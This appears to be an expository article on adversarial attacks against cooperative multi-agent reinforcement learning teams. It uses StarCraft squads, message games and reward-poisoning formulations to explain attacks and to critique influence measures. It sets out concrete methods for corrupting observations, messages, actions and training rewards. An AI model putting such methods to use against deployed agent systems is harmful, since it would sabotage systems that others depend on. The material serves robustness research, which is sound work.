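# Attacks on the interaction structure of cooperative reinforcement learning agents

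## How cooperative agents learn to rely on one another

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn to pursue one goal together. Each agent observes part of its surroundings, acts, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to increase a numerical reward that the whole team shares. Proposed uses include traffic control, power management and drone fleets. Agents that learn together adapt to one another, so each agent's behaviour works well mainly because of how the others behave. An adversary can exploit this dependence by falsifying a message, hiding a teammate from view or forcing one agent into an unexpected move, and can defeat the team this way without changing the rewards it learned from.

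### A squad as a Dec-POMDP

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. A ten-unit squad in the video game StarCraft II makes a convenient example. It consists of seven Marines, two Marauders and a Medivac, a flying medic that heals allies and cannot shoot. It fights an identical squad that a script controls. The battle goes by the name MMM and belongs to the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of combat tasks that Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, built for testing this kind of learning. The model has these elements:

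- **Agents**, numbered 1 to $n$. Here $n = 10$, one agent per unit.
- **State** $s$: everything true of the battlefield, including every unit's position and health, the Medivac's remaining energy and the delay before each weapon can fire again.
- **Actions**: at each step agent $i$ chooses $a^i$. A unit can move in four directions, stop, or attack a particular enemy within a range of 6. The Medivac heals a chosen ally instead of attacking. The ten choices together form the joint action $\mathbf{a}$.
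- **Transition function** $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$: the probability of each next state, which the game's rules determine.
- **Reward** $r$: one number per step for the whole team. The usual setting gives points for damage to enemies, 10 for a kill and 200 for winning.
- **Observations** $o^i$: what agent $i$ perceives of the state, in this case only units within a distance of 9.
- **Discount factor** $\gamma$: a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

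An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. Because a single observation gives little information, the policy's input is the agent's whole history of observations and actions, written $\tau^i$.

The agents train to maximise the return, the discounted sum of future rewards: $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$ With the usual $\gamma$ of 0.99, a victory bonus 100 steps away adds about 37% of its value to the return. The return can't be computed in advance, so learning algorithms estimate it with a value function. $Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected return if the team takes joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and then follows its policies.

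### Training together, acting apart

Ten units with up to 16 actions each have about a trillion possible joint actions at every step, far too many to compare one by one, and no unit sees the full state during battle. Most methods address both problems with centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, usually in a simulator, the algorithm has the full state and every agent's history. Afterwards, each agent acts on its own history, plus any messages the task allows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CTDE as the dominant approach to cooperative learning. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) contrasts it with central control during execution, which assumes fast and perfect communication, and with training each agent separately. CTDE affects security because no component has the full picture once the team is in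 use, and a unit with a false view of its teammates has little to check it against.

Central training still has to turn a team value into ten individual decisions. The shared reward does not show which unit earned it, a problem called credit assignment. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the field's key challenges. One approach, value decomposition, gives each agent a network that scores its own actions, $Q_i(\tau^i, a^i)$, and combines the ten scores into a team value, $Q_{tot}$. The simplest method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the scores.

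QMIX, the method that most of the attacks discussed here target, allows richer combinations. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, feed the individual scores into a mixing network under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

QMIX ensures that the team value, $Q_{tot}$, never falls when one agent's score rises. It does this by giving the mixing network only non-negative weights, which a separate network computes from the full state. The best joint action therefore consists of each agent's own highest-scoring action, so finding it takes ten short searches, one per agent, instead of a trillion comparisons. Training moves $Q_{tot}$ towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action. The mixing network is no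 longer needed after training.

The drawback is that under QMIX, each agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its teammates do at the same moment. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, some problems cannot be factorised this way. Rashid and colleagues give a two-agent game as an example. The table shows the game's true payoffs and, in brackets, the closest values by squared error that satisfy QMIX's condition.

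| | Teammate plays A | Teammate plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays A** | 2 (1.33) | 1 (1.33) |
| **Agent plays B** | 1 (1.33) | 8 (8) |

If the teammate plays A, the agent should play A too. But QMIX must rank B above A to represent the payoff of 8, and the condition then prevents A from scoring higher than B for any teammate action. The best fit gives each of the other three outcomes their average payoff. QMIX still finds the best joint action and values it correctly, and its only errors are in the values of the other three outcomes.

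Ordinary training makes this worse for rare actions. Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighted QMIX* that learning from recent experience weights each joint action by how often the team took it, so an error on a rare one adds almost nothing to the training loss. Most joint actions are very rare. In the standard SMAC settings, each agent acts at random in 5% of steps after an initial phase. Two given agents therefore both act at random in about one step in 400, and any particular pair of unusual moves is much rarer. This is a problem for an attacker who uses the team's value estimates to pick the most damaging move, because the estimates are least reliable for moves the team avoids.

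### Messages, sight and habit

Some teams exchange messages while they act, typically lists of numbers whose meaning emerges during training. Traffic Junction, a task in which cars follow fixed routes through a crossing and must not collide, shows how much these messages can matter. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) cites success rates of 93.0% for cars that share messages and 30.2% for cars that do not, and reproduces the lower figure. In *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (2016), cars that could see nothing still succeeded 90% of the time by communicating. But *Learning Individually Inferred Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* (2020) found that communication made little difference when cars could see a single neighbouring cell, because this gave them enough time to react. Teams rely on messages more when their agents can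 see less, so testing message attacks on agents that see well may be a poor guide to how the attacks affect agents that cannot see.

SMAC's standard agents send no messages and coordinate through what they see. For every living ally within range, a unit's observation lists distance, relative position, health, type and last action. When an ally is dead or out of range, all its entries become zero, as *SMAClite* (2023), a paper on a lighter version of the benchmark, also describes. Samvelyan and colleagues note that a unit therefore cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. If an attacker zeroes the entries of a healthy ally nearby, the unit cannot distinguish that ally from one that is dead or out of range.

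The third dependence involves no signal. During training, each agent adapts to partners who are also adapting, and the team develops matching habits. SMAC squads, for instance, need to concentrate fire on one enemy at a time without firing more shots than they need to kill it. Whether a unit should shoot depends on how many others will, and it has to decide before it sees their choices, so it relies on how its teammates behaved in training.

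In MMM, for example, the best policy has the Medivac fly to badly hurt allies and heal them. A wounded Marine can then stay in line and keep shooting, so the squad keeps its firepower for longer. The Marine can see the Medivac nearby but not the Medivac's energy, and it cannot ask for help. It stays because staying led to higher rewards throughout training.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an attacker drives the Medivac away. A sensible response is for wounded units to walk to the Medivac, get healed and return to the fight. Squads trained under repeated disruptions of this kind learned to do this. The behaviour rarely emerged in ordinary training, presumably because a Marine whose medic always comes has no reason to learn to look for it. Relying on the Medivac therefore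 makes an ordinarily trained squad strong but leaves it without a fallback, which an attacker can exploit by interfering with just one unit.

Losing a medic also makes a squad weaker, which could explain some of its defeats. To separate weakness from training, we can look at another test, in which Lee and colleagues disabled one randomly chosen unit in MMM. Squads with ordinary QMIX training won 51.0% of battles, down from 98.6%, while the squads trained under disruption won 92.7% with the same handicap. Nine units are evidently enough to win, so most of the ordinary squads' losses came from how they had learned to play, and only a small part from lost firepower.

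### Four questions about an attacker

"Attack" covers very different threats, and results make sense only alongside answers to four questions.

An attacker may change agents' observations, replace their actions, or tamper with messages and the links that carry them. It may also change the rewards, which is called reward corruption.

A white-box attacker knows the victims' networks and can calculate how a change in the input will shift the output. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge, but it can send inputs and study the responses, build a substitute network to develop attacks that may also work on the victims, or learn by trial and error against the victims themselves.

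An attack during training can teach the team the wrong behaviour, while an attack after training makes the learned policies fail without changing them. Reward corruption works only during training, since trained agents no longer use the reward.

An attack's budget limits how much the attacker may change. It might cap the size of a disturbance, the number of agents under attack or the share of steps at which the attacker may intervene.

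Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran two attacks on trained SMAC teams that show how far the answers can differ. The first, a white-box attack, calculated how each number in an agent's observation affected the score of the agent's preferred action, then shifted each number by 0.05 in the harmful direction. SMAC divides each number by its maximum, so this changes the observed distance to a teammate by less than half a unit of distance. On a map with two Stalkers and three Zealots a side, QMIX fell from 96.9% of battles won to 9.4%. MAPPO, a CTDE method that learns policies directly and uses a central value estimate only in training, fell from 100% to 65.6%. In the second, a black-box attack, the attacker took over one of the five units and trained it as a traitor against its teammates, whose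 policies stayed fixed, and neither QMIX nor MAPPO won any battles.

The traitor isn't necessarily the better attack, because the two attackers' budgets can't be measured on a common scale. One attacker changed many numbers slightly, while the traitor had complete control of a fifth of the team, and part of the damage came simply from the team having one fewer fighter. Each figure also rests on only 32 battles, so QMIX's 9.4% means three wins.

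### The test tasks

Four tasks recur in the research on these attacks.

SMAC is the most common benchmark. Its scenarios are named after their units, so 8m pits eight Marines against eight, and 2s3z has two Stalkers and three Zealots. The measure is the win rate, the percentage of battles in which the team destroys every enemy before time runs out. Evaluations typically use 32 battles per trained team, so one battle changes the rate by about three percentage points. Small differences are weak evidence unless they hold up over several training runs.

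**Level-Based Foraging** takes place on a grid containing food items. Each agent and each item has a level. An item can be collected only if the agents next to it that are loading at the same time have a combined level at least equal to the item's, so some items require more than one agent. Lee and colleagues used a 20-by-20 grid with six items, teams of 5, 10 or 15 agents, and a sight range of 3.

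**Predator-Prey** is a family of tasks in which a team of predators hunts prey. The rules vary from paper to paper, but in many versions two or more predators must close in together. Rashid and colleagues used a version that plain QMIX could not solve, because the value of attempting a capture depended on what the other predators did at that moment.

**Traffic Junction** is the standard test of communication between agents. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) describes an easy version with one junction on a 7-by-7 grid and a hard version with four junctions on an 18-by-18 grid and up to 20 cars. An episode lasts 40 steps and fails if there is a single collision. One misled car can therefore fail the whole episode, so success rates fall faster under attack than they would on a task that gives partial credit.

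## What interaction structure means and how it is measured

A team's interaction structure is the pattern of who can inform, observe or affect whom, and how strongly. Researchers usually draw it as a graph, with a point for each agent and a line, or edge, for each relationship, but they disagree on what an edge means. In some papers it means that one agent can send messages to another. In others it means that the team has to evaluate the two agents' actions together, or that one agent's behaviour depends statistically on the other's. One team can have three different graphs under these definitions, and an attack that damages one may leave the other two intact.

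### Channels, joint values and influence

A communication graph shows which agents can send messages to which others. Its edges depend on whether the agents are equipped to communicate. Cars in Traffic Junction can have edges, but standard SMAC units have none because they send no messages. A Byzantine edge is a faulty link in this graph whose messages an attacker may alter or drop.

A coordination graph shows which agents' actions the team has to value jointly. *Context-Aware Sparse Coordination Graphs* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) uses a task called Aloha, in which ten islands in a two-by-five array each have a queue of messages to transmit. A successful transmission earns the team 0.1, but if two neighbouring islands transmit at once, the messages collide and the team loses 10. Whether an island should transmit depends on what its neighbours do, so neighbours need an edge between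 them, even though each island observes only its own position and queue.

Statistical influence is the effect of one agent's behaviour on another's. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent in an apple-gathering game that learned to move only when it was going after an apple. Another agent could not see the apple, but it could see the first one move, and this changed what it was likely to do next. The first agent's movements worked as a signal without any message channel.

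The vocabulary often blurs these meanings. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "implicit coordination graph" for methods that compute edge weights from the agents' observations and treat them as the strength of influence. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from an "influence graph" of local interactions and spreads rewards along it to give each agent its own share of the value. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) links agents whose internal network states carry information about each other, and warns that these links are observational and not evidence of cause. Two Marines watching the same enemy could have a strong edge in such a graph even if neither would react to the other's actions.

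### Coordination graphs are built from values

A coordination graph is a way of writing the team's value function. Wang and colleagues use the form

$$Q_{tot}(\boldsymbol{\tau}, \mathbf{a}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} q_i(\tau^i, a^i) + \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{\{i,j\} \in E} q_{ij}(\tau^i, \tau^j, a^i, a^j),$$

where $E$ is the set of edges, $q_i$ scores one agent's action and $q_{ij}$ scores a pair of actions. If there are no edges, only the individual scores remain and the method becomes VDN, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2022) note in *Self-Organized Polynomial-Time Coordination Graphs*. Leaving out an edge thus amounts to assuming that the two agents' contributions simply add up.

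Wang and colleagues choose the edges from the learned payoffs. For each pair, they hold agent $i$'s action fixed, calculate how much the payoff varies across agent $j$'s actions, and take the largest result:

$$\zeta_{ij} = \max_{a^i} \operatorname{Var}_{a^j}\left[q_{ij}(\tau^i, \tau^j, a^i, a^j)\right].$$

They then keep the edges with the highest scores. If $q_{ij}$ holds the whole payoff in the earlier two-agent game with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8, an agent that plays A gets 2 or 1, with a variance of 0.25, and an agent that plays B gets 1 or 8, with a variance of 12.25. The edge's score is the larger variance, 12.25. Yang and colleagues go further and choose, at every step, the permitted graph with the highest estimated team value.

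This makes it hard to separate attacks on such a team's structure from attacks on its values, because a false value estimate can change the graph. Wang and colleagues found that the graph also affects which payoffs the agents learn, and that this loop made training unstable until they added safeguards. The agents also find their best joint action by passing several rounds of messages along the edges, so corrupting those messages interferes with both communication and the search for the highest value. The distinction is clearer for a QMIX squad, which has no pairwise payoffs or messages. There, an attacker can exploit only structure in the third sense, statistical influence, which needs a unit of measurement.

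### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes value $x$ with probability $p(x)$, it is

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and a coin that always lands heads has none. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Mutual information is the difference:

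$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. It is symmetric, so it cannot show which agent influences which. It also cannot exceed the smaller of the two entropies, so a one-bit message can share at most 1 bit with an action, however many actions there are. *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* uses this limit to compare messages of different sizes.

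Conditional mutual information, $I(X;Y \mid Z) = H(X \mid Z) - H(X \mid Y, Z)$, measures how much information $Y$ adds about $X$ when $Z$ is already known. The choice of $Z$ can greatly change this value, as a small game shows.

### The two-door game

Two agents face two doors, and each door is equally likely to be the right one. Agent 1 sees which door is right, opens it and sends agent 2 one bit indicating which door it is. Agent 2 sees only this bit and has learned to open the door it indicates. The team wins if both agents open the right door. An attacker can now tamper with the message.

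| Messages | Doors the agents open | Information their actions share | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Always the same | 1 bit | 100% |
| Random | The same half the time | 0 bits | 50% |
| Inverted | Always different | 1 bit | 0% |

Mutual information detects random messages but not inverted ones, even though inverted messages do more harm. Random messages make agent 2's choice independent of agent 1's. When messages are inverted, agent 2 always opens the door agent 1 did not choose, so its choice can still be predicted exactly from agent 1's.

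This is because mutual information measures how much an agent could still learn from a signal, while the win rate depends on how the agent uses the signal now. If agent 2 could retrain under the inverted messages, it would learn to open the door that the message does not name, and the team would win every time. Retraining could not help it with random messages, because they contain no information about the door.

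The two measures diverge further when the attacker inverts only some of the messages. Inverting either 11% or 89% of them at random halves the shared information to 0.5 bits, but the team wins 89% of its games in the first case and 11% in the second. An attacker trying to minimise mutual information would invert half the messages, which leaves the team winning half its games, while inverting all of them would minimise reward. Breaking the dependence between agents is therefore not, in general, the most damaging attack.

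Mutual information can also be zero when one agent responds to every message from another. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, where one agent truthfully announces its move and the other makes its best reply, which depends on payoffs that change at random every round. Averaged over rounds, the message and the reply share no information, although the second agent uses the message every time. The same thing happens in a variant of the two-door game where a sign that both agents can see reads "same" or "opposite" at random, and agent 2 has to open the same door as agent 1 or the other one accordingly. Over many rounds, the agents' door choices share 0 bits of information, but they share 1 bit when we condition on the sign. Conditioning on more information can therefore raise mutual information as well as lower it.

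The opposite error is to find communication when the listener ignores the messages. In experiments with simple payoff games, Lowe and colleagues found agents whose messages carried information about their own next actions but had no effect on the other agent. They recommend intervening by changing the message, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether the listener's action probabilities change. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) defines a version for several time steps as the entropy of the listener's action without the messages minus its entropy with them. Intervention can show that a message has an effect, which correlation cannot. It would still not reveal that the attacker in the two-door game inverts every message, because changing what agent 1 sends still changes agent 2's door.

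### Splitting influence into two parts

Lee and colleagues' attack, which hides teammates from one another and replaces some of their actions, rests on a formula for one group's influence on another. They divide the team into groups $G_1$ and $G_2$. Writing $\boldsymbol{\tau}_t$ for the joint history of all agents up to time $t$, they define the influence of $G_2$ on $G_1$ as

$$I(o_{t+1}^{G_1}, a_t^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t) = \underbrace{I(o_{t+1}^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid a_t^{G_1}, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)}_{\text{observation part}} + \underbrace{I(a_t^{G_1};\, a_t^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t)}_{\text{action part}}.$$

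The split follows from the chain rule of mutual information, so it holds for any variables. The observation part measures how much information the first group's next observations give about the second group's latest actions. For example, a Marine's next observation changes when a Medivac flies out of its sight. The action part measures how closely the two groups' simultaneous actions are related, and Lee and colleagues expect it to be large when the groups coordinate.

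That expectation conflicts with their own model of the team. In it, each agent chooses its action from its own history alone, and the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities:

$$P(a^{G_1}, a^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}) = \prod_{i \in G_1}\pi^i(a^i \mid \tau^i)\prod_{j \in G_2}\pi^j(a^j \mid \tau^j) = P(a^{G_1} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau})\,P(a^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}).$$

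If the joint probability of two groups of actions factorises like this, the groups are independent and their mutual information is zero. The action part is zero once the full joint history is given, however well the squad coordinates. *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about agents that see the whole state.

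In the two-door game, for example, the joint history includes which door is correct and the message. Anyone who knows both can predict both agents' choices, so learning agent 1's choice adds no information about agent 2's. The action part is therefore zero whether the messages are intact, random or inverted. The actions share 1 bit in the table only because the door affects both agents, and that bit disappears when the door is part of the condition.

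The action part can be above zero only if something links the agents' choices at the moment they make them. Jaques and colleagues' same-step measure of influence requires one agent to act first and the other to see its action before choosing. Ruan, Du and colleagues (2022) build a whole team this way in *GCS*, where a learned graph sets the order of decisions and each agent sees the current actions of those before it. Kim and colleagues keep the decisions simultaneous but give all agents the same random number, like a coin toss that everyone can see. The QMIX squads that Lee and colleagues attack have neither an acting order nor a shared random number.

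The formula also gives almost no weight to the most reliable teammates. If a Medivac always heals the most badly hurt ally in view, its history fully determines its action, leaving no entropy. The observation part cannot exceed that entropy, so it is also zero, although the Marines depend on the Medivac completely. Random exploration during training adds little entropy. With 5% random actions, a living unit in MMM has less than half a bit per action once its history is known. Given the full history, the formula measures only the unpredictable part of a teammate's behavior, so it misses the predictable behavior that agents learn to rely on during ordinary training.

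### What a learned estimator picks up

In practice, nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a StarCraft squad, so Lee and colleagues train networks to estimate them. For the action part, a network learns to predict the second group's actions from the first group's actions and the history. An action's score measures how much the prediction with that action differs from the prediction without it, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two probability distributions. Mutual information is the average of this score over the first group's actions. Since no score can be negative, an average of zero means that every action the group might take scores zero. In that case, an exact estimator would give the attacker no reason to prefer one action over another, and any differences between a trained estimator's scores come from something other than same-step influence.

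One likely source is an incomplete encoding of the history. A network has to compress a long joint history into a limited set of numbers, and the first group's actions can then supply information that the encoding lost. If the encoding in the two-door game left out the door and the message, the estimate of the action part would rise from 0 bits to 1. In a SMAC battle, if the encoding doesn't clearly record which enemy has just come into range, one Marine's decision to shoot helps to predict that its neighbour will shoot. This estimate does reflect coordination, because both Marines have learned to respond to the same events. But changing the first Marine's action would not change the second's at that step, so any harm would come later, when teammates see the result.

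Jaques and colleagues point out that the measure must condition on the other agent's internal memory as well as its current view, or earlier events will look like influence. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) measure how closely two agents' simultaneous actions are related given only their current observations. They often found such coupling across 37 test scenarios, but because the measure doesn't condition on the past, a high value may mean only that the agents remember the same events. They also measure how much a teammate's full history helps predict an agent's action beyond what the agent's own history predicts. Like the action part, this should be zero, because when an agent acts on its own history, a teammate's history adds no further information about its action. Any positive value must therefore come from approximating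 the histories.

The estimates can also reflect the attack itself. Lee and colleagues keep updating their networks during attacked play, with a new random division of the team in each episode. If the network cannot identify exactly which units are under attack, the hidden division may link several agents' actions, much as Kim and colleagues' shared random number does. The attacker also has to score actions that a trained squad almost never takes, such as a healthy Marine running away. These scores, like value estimates, are least reliable for rare actions, so replacing values with mutual information does not remove that weakness.

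The observation part is better justified, partly because of how Lee and colleagues estimate it. A network predicts an agent's next observation from the history, the agent's own action and a teammate's action. They then replace the teammate's action with one from another moment in the data and measure how much worse the prediction becomes. The teammate might never take the replacement action given that history, so a Medivac that always acts the same way given the history can get a high score even though its true conditional mutual information is zero. The estimate comes closer to measuring how much the agent's observation would change if the teammate had acted differently, which describes influence better than conditional mutual information does.

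That estimate still has two weaknesses. Lee and colleagues average the scores over a batch of samples, which could hide a teammate that matters only at rare moments. Such moments may be common. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to influence one another through messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also score each number in an observation separately against each teammate and add up the results. They prove that this sum is an upper bound, apart from a correction term, but the proof assumes that extra conditioning never raises mutual information, which the game with the sign contradicts. Two numbers in an observation could together reveal a teammate's action even if neither reveals anything alone. On 3m and 3s_vs_3z, where each side has three units, they estimated that the gap between the whole and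 the sum was close to zero, so the shortcut seems to work on small maps. They did not report the same check for larger squads, such as those on MMM, where many more combinations of observations and teammates could matter.

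## Reward corruption, value-minimising attacks and interaction attacks

Reward corruption changes the reward signal from which cooperative agents learn, and so changes what they learn to pursue. A value-minimising attack leaves rewards alone and forces agents into bad moves, choosing its interference to make their estimated value as low as possible. An interaction attack corrupts messages, links or agents' views of one another, or aims to break the dependence between their actions. The last two categories overlap, since an attacker might falsify a message to lower the team's value. It therefore helps to distinguish what an attacker changes from what it is trying to achieve.

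### Poisoning a record of past play

Agents learn which actions are good from the rewards that follow them, so an attacker who controls the rewards can choose what they learn. The learning process can still work perfectly, but the value function converges to the return defined by the false rewards, and the agents learn to perform the attacker's task well.

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from an offline dataset, a fixed record of past play. The attacker picks a target policy and tries to make the agents learn it while changing the recorded rewards as little as possible. Each agent may have its own reward, and a cooperative team is the special case in which all the rewards are equal. The table gives the paper's two-player example, with agent 1's reward first in each cell.

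| | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Agent 1 plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both agents to play action 1. Each agent already earns one point more from action 1 than from action 2, whatever the other does, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything.

An attacker who poisons each learner separately misses that action 1 already earns one point more than action 2, whichever action the teammate takes. In one agent's record alone, action 1 earned either 3 or 1 and action 2 earned either 2 or 0, so which looks better depends on how often each reward appears. Suppose the dataset contains 90 rounds of each combination in which the actions differ and 10 of each in which they match. Action 1 then averages (10 × 3 + 90 × 1) / 100 = 1.2, and action 2 averages (90 × 2 + 10 × 0) / 100 = 1.8. Action 2 looks better only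 because the teammate was usually playing action 1 in those rounds. To reverse the ranking, the attacker has to change each agent's rewards by more than 60 points in total. If the agents can see each other's recorded actions, these changes are unnecessary.

Wu and colleagues' attacker instead considers the agents together. For a game with a single decision, it solves

$$\min_{\hat r} \sum_{i,k} \lvert \hat r_{ik} - r_{ik} \rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar R_i(a^i_\star, \mathbf{a}^{-i}) - \bar R_i(a^i, \mathbf{a}^{-i}) \geq \iota$$

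for every agent $i$, every combination $\mathbf{a}^{-i}$ of the other agents' actions, and every action $a^i$ other than the target action $a^i_\star$. Here $r_{ik}$ is agent $i$'s recorded reward in round $k$ and $\hat r_{ik}$ is the poisoned version, so the attacker minimises the total size of the changes. $\bar R_i$ is agent $i$'s average poisoned reward over the rounds in which the team played the joint action in brackets, and $\iota$ is a small positive margin. Every poisoned reward must also stay between $-b$ and $b$.

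The constraint makes the target action a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the agent's best choice whatever the others do. The attacker therefore only has to assume that the learners will play a dominant strategy if one exists. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. It has a solution whenever $\iota \leq 2b$, because the attacker can set the reward to $b$ for the target action and $-b$ for every other action.

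Many learners allow for sampling error, so the attacker must make the target action's lowest plausible value exceed the highest plausible value of every alternative. In a game of $H$ steps, this is possible if $\iota \leq 2b - (H+1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the largest margin of error in the estimated rewards. More data shrinks $\rho$ and so makes this condition easier to satisfy, provided that the attacker can alter all of the data.

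Making an action dominant also changes the interaction structure. The agent's best action no longer depends on what its teammates do, although their choices may still affect its reward. The attacker has removed the agent's reason to pay attention to its teammates without altering any messages or observations.

A shared reward can reduce the total change an attacker has to make. In the earlier game with payoffs of 2, 1, 1 and 8, suppose the attacker wants both agents to play A, which pays them 2. If each agent has its own copy of the reward, the attacker can make A dominant by lowering both copies of the 8 to just under 1, a total change of slightly more than 14 for each recorded round of that outcome. If the agents share one reward, the attacker lowers only one 8, a change of slightly more than 7. If a central learner simply looks for the best joint action, the attacker only has to lower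 the 8 to just under 2, a change of slightly more than 6.

However, the guarantees require every joint action to appear in the dataset for every state and step, and Wu and colleagues prove that without this there are learners the attack cannot control. A StarCraft squad with a trillion possible joint actions will never produce such a dataset. They also show that in some games the minimum attack cost grows exponentially with the number of agents. This growth offers limited protection, because a dataset that covers every joint action also grows exponentially, and in their example the cost per recorded reward stays about the same.

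### Corrupting agents as they learn

An attacker has more ways to interfere with agents that learn by acting. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) considers an attacker positioned between the agents and their environment, who can replace actions before they reach the environment and change rewards before they reach the agents. The attack's cost is the number of replaced actions plus the total size of the reward changes, and its loss is the number of times an agent departs from the target policy. Liu and Lai call an attack efficient and successful if both cost and loss grow more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker then needs to interfere in a shrinking share of steps.

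They prove that in some games, attackers who can change only rewards or only actions cannot achieve this, even if they know everything about the game. A simple example shows why changing rewards may not be enough. The target policy earns a lot in a rich state and little in a poor state. It leads from one starting point to the rich state and from another to the poor state, but a different action at the second starting point would lead to the rich state. The attacker can cut that action's immediate reward to zero, but the agents will still take it for the rewards that follow. To stop them, the attacker would have to lower the rewards in the rich state or raise those on the way to the poor state, and would have to do so in every episode.

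An attacker who can only replace actions cannot make the alternatives look worse than the target policy if that policy already gives the agents the lowest reward available. An attacker who can also change rewards can replace an action and lower its reward. Liu and Lai's mixed attack, which does both, works against any learners whose regret, the gap between their reward and that of the best fixed policy in hindsight, grows more slowly than the number of steps. The attacker needs to know the target policy but not the environment or the learning algorithm.

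If agents share what they observe, an attacker may not need to reach all of them. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* that false rewards given to one agent can mislead the whole group.

Some learning problems resist reward corruption by their nature. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give an exact test for single agents in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of features that describe each state and action. The test looks for false rewards that meet two main conditions:

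- The target policy's own rewards stay the same, so the attacker pays nothing once the agent complies.
- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action's value exceeds that of every alternative by at least $\epsilon$.

If the largest achievable $\epsilon$ is positive, an attack can succeed with total corruption that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is zero or negative, no such attack exists, even against a learner with no defences. This can happen because actions share features. For example, if the target action's features are the average of two other actions' features, its value is always the average of theirs, so no false reward can raise it above both.

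Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on linear models they had learned from three standard control tasks. The attacker succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classed as robust. They caution that the original tasks, which are not linear, may behave differently. The theorem assumes a single learner, so it does not show when an attacker can corrupt a team whose members act on separate histories.

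### Coordinating on the wrong door

In the two-door game, an attacker who controls the training rewards can leave the message unchanged and reward the agents when both open the wrong door. Agent 1 then learns to open the wrong door, and agent 2 learns to follow it there. Their choices always match, so they still share 1 bit of information. The agents earn the full training reward every time, even though they lose every game.

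Inverted messages produce the same two figures, but in that case the agents have learned to win and the attack sends them to different doors. Under the false reward, the agents open the same door and coordinate perfectly on the wrong aim. An observer who measured only the mutual information between their choices could not distinguish this team from one that had not been attacked.

Suppose the attacker instead reverses the sign of the reward for winning and leaves the reward for every other outcome at zero. The agents now only need to avoid both opening the right door. Agent 1 can ensure this alone by always opening the wrong door, and agent 2 then has no reason to read the message. So reward corruption can preserve coordination or make it unnecessary, depending on which rewards the attacker changes.

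### Forcing the lowest-valued action

A value-minimising attack usually takes over an agent for one step and replaces its action with the one that its own value network scores lowest:

$$\tilde{a}^i = \arg\min_{a^i} Q_i(\tau^i, a^i).$$

The attacker reads the value estimates to choose its move, but corrupts neither the estimates nor the rewards. If the squad then loses a unit, the low reward that follows accurately reflects that loss.

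With QMIX, the attacker can make this choice by looking at only one agent's scores. The condition on QMIX's mixing network ensures that the agent's lowest-scoring action also gives the lowest team value for any given actions by its teammates.

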